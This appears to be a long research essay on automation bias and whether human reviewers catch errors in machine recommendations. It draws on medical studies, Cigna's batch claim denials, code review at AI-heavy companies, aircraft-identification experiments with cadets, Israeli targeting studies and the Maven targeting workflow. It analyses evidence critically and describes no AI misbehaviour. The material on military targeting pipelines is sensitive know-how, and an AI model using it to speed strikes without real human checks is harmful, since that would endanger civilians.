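According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review of AI in medicine, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are all common in a wartime headquarters. The review adds that clinicians reportedly defer most when the machine classifies a case as normal. The military equivalent would be software that shows no civilians near a target.

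The experimental evidence on workload is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues varied the complexity of prescribing tasks and interrupted some of the participants. Neither change affected how much participants over-relied on the software. We therefore can't assume that a heavier workload always makes reviewers miss more errors, or that reviewers will be careful if they aren't busy or interrupted.

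The difficulty of checking may matter more than how busy the reviewer is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Suppose an officer can confirm a building's location on a map that is already open, but must send a request to another unit and wait 20 minutes to confirm who is inside. Even with plenty of time, the officer might skip the second check because it is a nuisance. Time pressure would then mainly reduce checks that were already hard. This would explain why a mild interruption has no effect in a prescribing experiment, where the information needed for checking is easy to reach.

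When a system is highly accurate, reviewers come to see opening files as a waste of time. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, a reviewer will usually open many files in a row without finding an error. Research on visual search has found a related effect, that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Airport X-ray screening is the usual example, since a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb.

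A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean that more mistakes get through, though. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 40 get through. A better version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Because errors are now rare, reviewers catch just 20% of them, but only 16 get through.

But the reviewers used to remove 60 errors and now remove four, so nearly all the protection comes from the software. If the software's error rate rises again, the reviewers will be out of practice. At their new catch rate, they would miss 80 of every 100 errors, twice as many as before the upgrade. A headquarters that judges its system only by results would not notice this risk.

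### Claims that doctors denied in batches

Company records sometimes show how long people spend on review in their ordinary work, which experiments cannot. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

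Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, the doctors did not see the patients' records and signed the denials in batches. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

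One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work, which is too little to read any individual files. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for five people.

Cigna says the story contained factual errors and gross mischaracterisations. According to the company, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and matches codes without using AI. Cigna also says the review happens after treatment, so patients do not go without care, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. Cigna (2023) made similar points in a July press release, which presented PxDx as a way to pay physicians faster.

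Much of this is a reasonable defence of the matching rule. If the list of accepted diagnoses is sound, most denials may be correct whoever signs them. But the software paid the 94% automatically, so that figure doesn't measure what doctors contributed to the rest, which is what ProPublica's figure covers. PxDx is also an older kind of simple lookup that a doctor could redo by hand. The approvals were therefore fast because of how Cigna organised the work, not because of machine learning.

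Neither account gives the share of errors that reviewers caught, because neither establishes how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Appeals are a poor measure of wrong denials, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. One patient who did appeal, a physician, was turned down the first time by another Cigna doctor. He won seven months after his blood test, when an outside reviewer read his record.

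Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) covers the first major ruling, from the end of March 2025. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed that an algorithm could make the decision “so long as a medical director pushes the button”. He let part of the case proceed and dismissed other claims, some of which the plaintiffs could amend. At that stage he had to decide only whether the plaintiffs had stated a plausible claim, so he has not ruled on what Cigna's doctors did.

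A third plaintiff left the case on 12 August through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. Later that month the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which the plaintiffs would ask the court on 29 October to let them sue on behalf of a larger class of patients. The earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. Drozd was interpreting insurance plans, so his ruling has no force in military law, but it shows a court refusing to treat a doctor's signature as proof that the doctor made the decision.

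### Code review when output doubled

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A programmer submits a change, colleagues can comment on it, and someone approves it before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year.

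| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people acted as reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. For every 100 changes submitted before, there were now about 310. Of these, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

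Reviewers therefore did about as much careful work as before. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Comments are only a rough sign of substantive review, because someone can read a change closely and have nothing to add. But it would be a strange coincidence if the additional changes were the ones that needed no comment. The pattern looks much more like reviewers dividing a fixed amount of attention among more changes, as we would expect from the arithmetic of reviewer-hours.

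Scrutiny fell across all the work, about 90% of which was AI-written by the end, but reviewers did not go easier on AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-written changes also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

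He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They also found that the share of changes that reverted an earlier one declined slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Together, these results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

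Merge and revert rates are poor evidence that human review still worked. A merge rate is a kind of approval rate, and a reviewer who finds a bug will often ask the author to fix it and then approve the change, so the catch doesn't lower the merge rate. Reverts count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing. A steady revert rate would also result if the automated reviewers had successfully replaced the human ones, if human review had never caught much, or if undiscovered defects were building up. He and colleagues say that their measures miss incidents and maintainability problems.

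The number of errors can also grow while their share stays flat. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times because developers submitted many more changes. If 2% of strikes hit the wrong target, doubling the number of strikes doubles the number of wrong strikes, and a strike, unlike a code change, cannot be undone.

He and colleagues studied a single enthusiastic company, but other code records are broadly consistent with theirs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and measures how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a merged change. For the heaviest users of AI agents, the rate dropped from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In a fixed group of active projects, it dropped to 40%. AI-written changes had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than other changes, but this gap disappeared after weighting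 by contributor, which suggests that it came from a small number of very prolific people.

Results from two studies of coding agents are more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were merged faster than human ones, but that changes from four of the five agents drew more comments on average. People can therefore approve changes quickly and still review them actively, at least when the changes are small and well defined.

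### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka ran a second experiment to see what would make people check the aid's instructions. In it, 144 students did a similar cockpit task, alone or in pairs, and the aid gave six wrong instructions. The second person in each pair helped monitor the same screen while doing arithmetic problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Some students were told only that they could verify the instructions, and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, and was taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

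Neither the second person nor the on-screen prompt made a difference. Students who knew that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those ordered to verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and those who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59. The briefing on bias thus raised the share of wrong instructions caught from about 36% to 57%, a useful gain for a short briefing, but it did not reduce errors of omission. It is easier to doubt an instruction on the screen than to notice a missing one, so an officer who knows about automation bias may still not look for a clinic that the software left out.

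The evidence that accountability makes people check more is weaker. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement. This could help investigators after a bad strike, but on this evidence it would not by itself make that person check more.

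*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, although many designers hope they will help reviewers spot bad advice. This makes sense if people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of quality. When the same system labels a warehouse a depot and writes a paragraph explaining why, the paragraph takes longer to read than the label but adds no independent evidence.

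*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports an experiment in which doctors attempted a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was misleading, the second attempt often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not fix this. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the first odds ratio that runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900. The doctors also tended to rate the misleading answers neutrally or badly, so some may have distrusted the model but not known the diagnosis themselves, which means the study shows little about blind trust.

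Having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's is more promising in principle, because it exposes disagreements that somebody then has to resolve. The blood-disease study used this order, but comparing one attempt with the next cannot show whether committing to an answer first helped. For a targeting staff, the method would suit narrow questions, such as having an analyst label a vehicle in an image before seeing the software's label. It would not suit searching for targets, because no analyst can independently draw up a list from thousands of images. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the task without the machine, so a staff could use it only for a sample or for the most dangerous cases.

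Airport security routinely tests screeners with planted threats. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag, and the screener finds out straight away whether the threat was planted. Screeners therefore see threats more often, so paying attention is sometimes rewarded, and supervisors get a running catch rate. Real bombs are too rare to show whether the practice helps screeners catch more of them, and screeners might learn to recognise the library of planted images.

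An airport can plant test images during live operations because the screener gets a message before anyone acts on the image, and missing one harms nobody. A military version would have to be limited to exercises and replays, which would make it less useful because officers on a real shift would know that every item was genuine.

### What carries over to a military staff

Students and radiologists followed wrong advice with the contrary evidence in front of them, and clinicians accepted wrong readings of heart traces in routine care. Military officers are probably susceptible to the same error. Skitka's result for two-person crews is particularly relevant to an approval chain in which the lawyer and the commander read the same package. It does not apply to a vetting team that retrieves its own images and intercepts, because the second crew member in the experiment had no separate source of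 information.

The records from Cigna and the software company support a narrower conclusion, that an institution can keep a human approval step while the work behind it shrinks. The same can happen in a military headquarters. How much the work shrinks depends on incentives. Programmers often have to repair what they break, which gives them a reason to check, but even they came to review less. Cigna's doctors worked under a system that saved money on each denial, and the cost of a mistake fell on a patient who would probably not appeal. Targeting resembles the insurance case because the people harmed by a mistake are outside the organisation and cannot object beforehand. But an officer who may kill a family has a much stronger reason to be careful than a doctor who refuses to pay for a $350 blood test. These civilian studies do not measure how much difference that makes.

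The civilian results may also be too optimistic, because nobody was trying to deceive the machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may keep making confident errors on an unfamiliar kind of case, which a busy clinician then does not question. Such cases arise in medicine by accident, when a hospital buys a new scanner or its mix of patients changes, but an enemy who learns what military software looks for can create them on purpose, for example by parking rocket launchers under market awnings or painting decoys to look like launchers. The software's accuracy could then fall within days, while officers still reviewed its output with the habits they formed when it was nearly always right.

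## Experiments on military targeting decisions

Psychologists could plant errors in a targeting task, as they do in cockpit simulators and sets of mammograms, but few have tried this with soldiers. Most targeting experiments measure something easier, such as whether people change an answer or approve a strike after receiving a machine's advice. These results show how much people trust the machine, but not how many of its errors they catch.

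### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several US allies. Participants compared each aircraft with a guide to three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape.

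Participants started with five untimed practice pictures and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had seven or ten seconds to decide on each of ten test pictures, which had some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, an adviser offered its own identification, and participants could keep or change theirs. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized all of this, including whether the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so the adviser did no better than chance, but participants did not know that.

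Participants changed their answer in 23% of the cases in which they received advice. The description of the adviser had a small effect. Calling the AI extensively tested raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points, about half as much as making the picture harder did. Participants' skill had a larger effect. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

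Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of its advice, those who had used a few applications would trust it too much, and experts would know when to check it. The results seem to fit, as the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

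The fall in switching at high background scores is less certain than the rise at low ones. In the fitted equation, the log-odds of changing an answer (the logarithm of the chance of changing divided by the chance of not changing) vary with the background score b as 1.289b − 1.547b², which peaks at a score of about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the equation links more background with more switching. It predicts that 16% would switch only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the published summary was 0.86, where it predicts about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale. The raw averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, but few people scored near the expert end, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

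The measure counts people who accept a good correction together with those who accept a bad one, so the curve describes reliance in general, not over-reliance. Another result suggests that knowledge of AI does help. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than a right answer into a wrong one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

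The more serious problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing lose nothing by adopting the adviser's guess instead. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft, so the views of political elites are not needed. That may be so, but an air force would train those personnel until they scored much better than chance.

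### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of the cadets' compulsory international relations course had invited 529 cadets to take part for a tiny amount of extra credit. The researchers compared the participants with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

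Kahn and colleagues thought the cadets might do worse than the public, because future officers expect to fight at high speed and know their own limits, and so might defer to a machine. But they thought the cadets might instead do better, because West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and because cadets expect to use such systems in combat. The researchers also wanted to measure algorithm aversion, because rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Their example is the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

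The cadets changed their answers after 14% of the advice they received, compared with 23% for the public. To measure how often people made mistakes, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check it against the guide. They counted switching to a wrong identification as automation bias and failing to follow a correct one as algorithm aversion.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | Matched public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
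|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Did not follow right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of trials with right advice | about 90% | about 89% |

Kahn and colleagues' main figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, are the shares of all trials in which participants followed wrong advice. Only about half of the trials had wrong advice, so the rates among those trials are roughly twice as high. The paper's statistical model, which uses only those trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, gives similar rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

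The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, whichever denominator we use. The evidence is decent but not overwhelming, because it is based on 20 mistakes by cadets. In a simple comparison, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below one in 1,000. In the model, which accounts for the same person giving several answers, it is about one in 100.

If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, the cadet had no reason to switch. The study does not count such cases as automation bias, but the cadet still missed the error, so the cadets' catch rate cannot be found by subtracting 8% from 100%.

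The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret because they almost certainly count some cadets who agreed with the adviser as rejecting its recommendation. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly didn't need to switch when the adviser gave the same answer. This would help explain why the figures show cadets rejecting nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it and not because they distrust the machine.

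A rough adjustment is possible if we assume that people's first answers were right as often as during practice, which was 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public. Cadets received right advice in about 258 trials and would have started about 59 of those with a wrong answer. They corrected about 29, so they turned down roughly half the corrections they needed. The public would have started about 382 of 796 such trials with a wrong answer and corrected about 78, turning down roughly 80% of the corrections they needed. Neither percentage is precise, because the test pictures were harder than the practice ones. But cadets may well have been much less averse to the algorithm than the public, despite the reported tie.

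### Whether training explains the difference

Defense One (2026) reported that West Point cadets can be trained to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but say they cannot prove it, because they did not test cadets before and after a course or randomly choose which cadets took one. The cadets also differed from the public sample in many ways besides training. They all attended a selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and more of them had studied science or engineering.

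The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, and someone who can see that the wing tip is wrong has less need of general scepticism about AI. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five pictures are a poor measure of skill, so the adjustment is probably incomplete.

The three years between the surveys may also explain some of the gap. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because recognising an aeroplane does not depend on knowing about technology, but their argument doesn't apply to the decision to accept an AI's advice. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by 2025 many young people had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. A new survey of civilian American students would show how much of the gap remains.

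Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the result either. The cadets had an average background score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public, but a higher score did not predict fewer mistakes in the model. The model is linear, so it could miss a rise followed by a fall. But Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve peaks almost exactly at 0.41, so it gives no reason to expect unusually careful cadets. This comparison is loose because the later study gave the quiz questions more weight. A proper test of training would randomly assign half of a class to take the AI course before the experiment and the other half to take it afterwards.

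The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the matched public barely reacted to this. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as justified confidence, meaning trust that follows evidence of reliability. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. If a contractor exaggerated how well it had tested a targeting system, officers with the same habit would defer to the system more.

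### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came much closer to a real targeting decision. Their article *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project was designed to show participants intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. The aim was to test whether they would defer to the AI because it seemed more objective, or prefer the human source because of concerns about the AI's limits and who is accountable for its mistakes.

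Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry about automation bias, that soldiers will accept a target because a machine proposed it, since the sample was large and military and the display was realistic. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. His essay and the article's abstract give the direction of the effect but not its size. A preference of two percentage points would hardly change what a headquarters does, while one of 20 points would mean that officers were rejecting many targets just because software had found them.

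Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap between the human source and the AI among participants who saw it. The abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reprinted on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), claims only that explanations reduce algorithm aversion. This weaker claim is safer, because an experiment that finds no clear difference has not shown that the difference is zero.

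According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the extra detail was three pieces of source data for each strike, which appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the finding comes from comparing two experiments, and differences between their participants could explain some of it. The same reader notes that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Wanting revenge has no bearing on whether a building contains a rocket launcher, so this would be a worrying sign about the quality of review, whatever the source of the intelligence.

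### Why distrust of a machine is not the same as review

People who prefer human analysts could still review the machine's targets either carefully or hardly at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, helps to explain why. It treats people's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones as separate from their readiness to reject any recommendation.

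In an invented example, one in ten target recommendations is wrong. An officer reads each target package and forms a level of suspicion that averages 0 for right recommendations and 1.5 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The officer rejects a human analyst's target if suspicion is above 2, but rejects a machine's target if it is above 1, because the officer distrusts machines. A colleague uses the same thresholds but does not read the packages, so the colleague's suspicion averages 0 whether the target is right or wrong.

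| Reviewer and source | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations rejected | All recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the package, human source | 2% | 31% | 95% |
| Reads the package, machine source | 16% | 69% | 79% |
| Doesn't read it, human source | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Doesn't read it, machine source | 16% | 16% | 84% |

An experiment would need separate approval rates for right and wrong targets to distinguish the officer who reads from the one who doesn't. If it recorded only approvals, both would appear averse to the algorithm, by 16 percentage points for the officer who reads and 14 for the other. Yet the officer who reads catches 69% of the machine's errors, while the other rejects 16% of all targets, right or wrong. The published summaries of the Israeli experiments report willingness to approve, not the share of errors caught.

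In the example, distrust also more than doubled the catch rate of the officer who read the packages, but it led that officer to reject one valid target in six. The Israeli result is therefore mildly reassuring if officers also look at the evidence.

A comparison with human analysts doesn't rule out automation bias either, because that bias depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose human analysts are right about 95% of targets and the software about 70%. An officer who approves 90% of the analysts' targets and 80% of the software's prefers the analysts, but still approves more of the software's targets than are right. An experiment can detect this only if it accounts for the accuracy of both sources.

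The same gap in the evidence affects the finding on explanations. Extra information that makes officers more willing to approve the machine's targets is an improvement if they approve more of the right ones, but if they also approve more of the wrong ones, the catch rate falls. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but a thoughtful evaluation can still be wrong. Source data is more promising than the written justifications that sometimes misled people in civilian studies, because an officer can check an image or an intercept against something else. Researchers could test whether it works by giving officers the source data for a set of targets that includes planted errors, some of which the data would expose.

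### Advice that people ignore and systems they distrust

The Australian Army Research Centre has described a project in which researchers put participants through realistic simulations that called for moral decisions about lethal force. They recorded what participants did instead of relying only on a survey. The findings suggest that people may not always consider what a decision-support system tells them, as most researchers assume they will.

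When an experiment finds that an AI's information had no detectable effect on decisions, it is hard to know what that means for review. Participants may have weighed the information and rejected it, not looked at it, or already reached the same conclusion. The experiment may also have missed a small but real effect. With 50 people in each of two groups and about half of them choosing to fire, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±20 percentage points. Ignoring the AI protects a soldier from its wrong advice, but a soldier who ignores a correct warning, such as one about a child in the doorway, is worse off than one who never had the AI.

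Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who studies trust in military AI, has used a different method, the conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people descriptions of systems whose features vary at random and ask how much they trust each one. Researchers then average the ratings of all the systems with a given feature to see how much that feature matters. His article for West Point's Modern War Institute reports that US service members question the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depends on a system's technical specifications, how effective they think it is, and how it is regulated.

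Conjoint experiments are good at separating features that normally go together. For instance, a real autonomous system might be both more effective and less closely supervised, but an experiment can vary the two independently. However, participants only rate a description and do not see a recommendation that may be wrong, so the method cannot measure how much people review recommendations.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers can support the use of technologies they do not trust, and calls this a serious problem. Endorsing a technology is a more general decision than approving a strike, so these officers might not approve targets they doubted. Still, people often use tools they distrust because their employer chose them or the alternative is slower. We therefore cannot infer how often officers will refuse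 a target from a survey that finds them sceptical.

### How a headquarters differs from these experiments

The aircraft task may overstate how independent people would be at work, because participants had to answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their first answer. An officer who reviews a list of targets usually sees the software's conclusion first and has no earlier judgment to defend. Researchers could measure the difference by showing half of the participants the advice before the picture.

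The advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than a military would tolerate. People who could check such advice against the pictures had good reason to be suspicious of it. Civilian research suggests that people are less watchful when software is usually right.

Fatigue and habit had little chance to develop, because the median cadet finished the whole survey, including the questions about AI, in 12 minutes. Each cadet saw ten pictures with a random adviser, and so received wrong AI advice on an easier picture only about once. The experiment can therefore compare large groups, but it cannot show whether a particular cadet is a reliable reviewer, or how that cadet would perform after approving 400 correct recommendations in a row.

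Participants had only seconds to identify each aircraft, but no other work piled up while they decided, and changing an answer took about as much effort as keeping it. At a headquarters, approving a target may take one click, while rejecting it means writing down a reason, asking another unit for a newer image and explaining the delay. A queue of 60 target packages makes approval more attractive, even to an officer who does not trust the software. Participants also had to call each aircraft friendly or enemy, with no option to say that the evidence was insufficient, even when one of the features was completely hidden. A real crew might have been able to wait for a better view.

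A superior who wants more targets could weaken review by pressing officers to approve them. In the signal detection example, the officer who read the packages rejected machine targets above a suspicion level of 1 and caught 69% of the errors. If the commander complains about every rejection, the officer may start rejecting only targets above 2, and the catch rate would fall to 31%. The officer could still tell errors from valid targets as well as before, and would report the same distrust of the software in a survey. None of the published descriptions of these experiments mentions a superior who pressed participants to approve more targets.

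Standing orders could have an even stronger effect. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the harm would then come from senior officers' decisions rather than the operator's bias. This is one way the Israeli experiments and the accounts of hurried approvals in Gaza could both be accurate. Officers may hesitate over a machine's target when left to decide for themselves, but approve it if their commander has ordered them to treat the machine's output as reliable.

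Kahn and colleagues suggest testing such orders with teams in a laboratory. In such a test, 20 officers might review the same 200 target packages, ten of them wrong, after being told to use their own judgment. Another 20 would review the same packages after an order saying that the command has approved the system and expects them to act on its recommendations. Across its 20 officers, each group would face 200 planted errors, so the margin of error on the share it catches would be about ±7 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same officer tend to be alike. That would be precise enough to show whether an order makes careful reviewers approve targets without checking them.

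Repeating the existing experiments with other participants would also be useful. Cadets have studied military decisions but have not had to run a targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, officers from other services and people in mid or late career, whose age and experience could make them more or less likely to follow a machine.

Kahn and colleagues could not test for errors of omission in the aircraft experiments, because participants always had a picture in front of them and could not revise their answer when no adviser was available. This gap matters because the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment missed about 40% of the events that their computer aid failed to announce.

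Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes what this could look like in a strike. Aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, the targeting screen is full of buildings and heat signatures, and the software highlights one building. Talbert worries that the software selects which options the commander sees before the commander can compare them. The commander may review the highlighted building carefully, and even with suspicion, but that review does not cover the launcher two streets away that the software left off the screen, or the clinic that it failed to mark.

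An officer who distrusts an AI-generated target list can reject every doubtful item on it and still not discover what is missing. To test whether people catch omissions, researchers would have to leave something important out of the AI's output, such as a clinic or a better target, give participants access to the raw images that show it, and count how many search the images.

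## What US exercises measured

Military exercises are well suited to testing whether reviewers catch errors, because the organisers know where every target is and what it is. But the US Army and Air Force have mostly published speed figures from theirs. The best-known figures come from Scarlet Dragon, an Army exercise series that shaped the Maven Smart System, and DASH, a set of Air Force experiments with software that proposes weapons and plans.

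### From a yellow box to a fire order

Maven shows information from many sources on one map. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the label. In this first check, the analyst decides only what the object is, not whether to attack it.

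If the staff proposes the object as a target, Maven sends the request through the chain of command to someone with the authority to approve it, who makes the second decision. A user then views the nearby aircraft and launchers, which an algorithm ranks, and compares how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. The user picks one and orders the strike. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, after that approval Maven automatically sends the target information and the order to the artillery unit.

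Staffs used to do this work across eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, which is less than 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Much of the work that Maven removes may therefore be searching and copying rather than checking.

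Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that users of such systems can also redesign the workflow so that steps happen one after another or in parallel. How many people check a target, and whether one of them sees another's objection before deciding, therefore depends partly on how a headquarters sets up its software.

Large language models have since added recommendations that are harder to review. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the reporter Katrina Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the vehicle inside it, but checking a claim that 3,000 detections indicate preparations for an attack could take days.

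### Scarlet Dragon from 2020 to 2025

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, first tried Maven in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the test did not go especially well. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints the opening of Manson's Bloomberg article about a trial at the base that summer. A program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

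The first exercise called Scarlet Dragon followed that December. C4ISRNET reports that an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and that a Marine missile system then hit it. The hit counted as a success, which is reasonable for a first test of the connections, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy that a good reviewer would reject.

The corps then repeated the exercise on a roughly 90-day cycle, in which developers changed the software and soldiers tried it again. The rounds progressed from simulations to firing live ammunition at practice targets. Other US services connected their own systems in 2021, NATO members took part in 2023, and the corps had completed at least ten rounds by August 2024.

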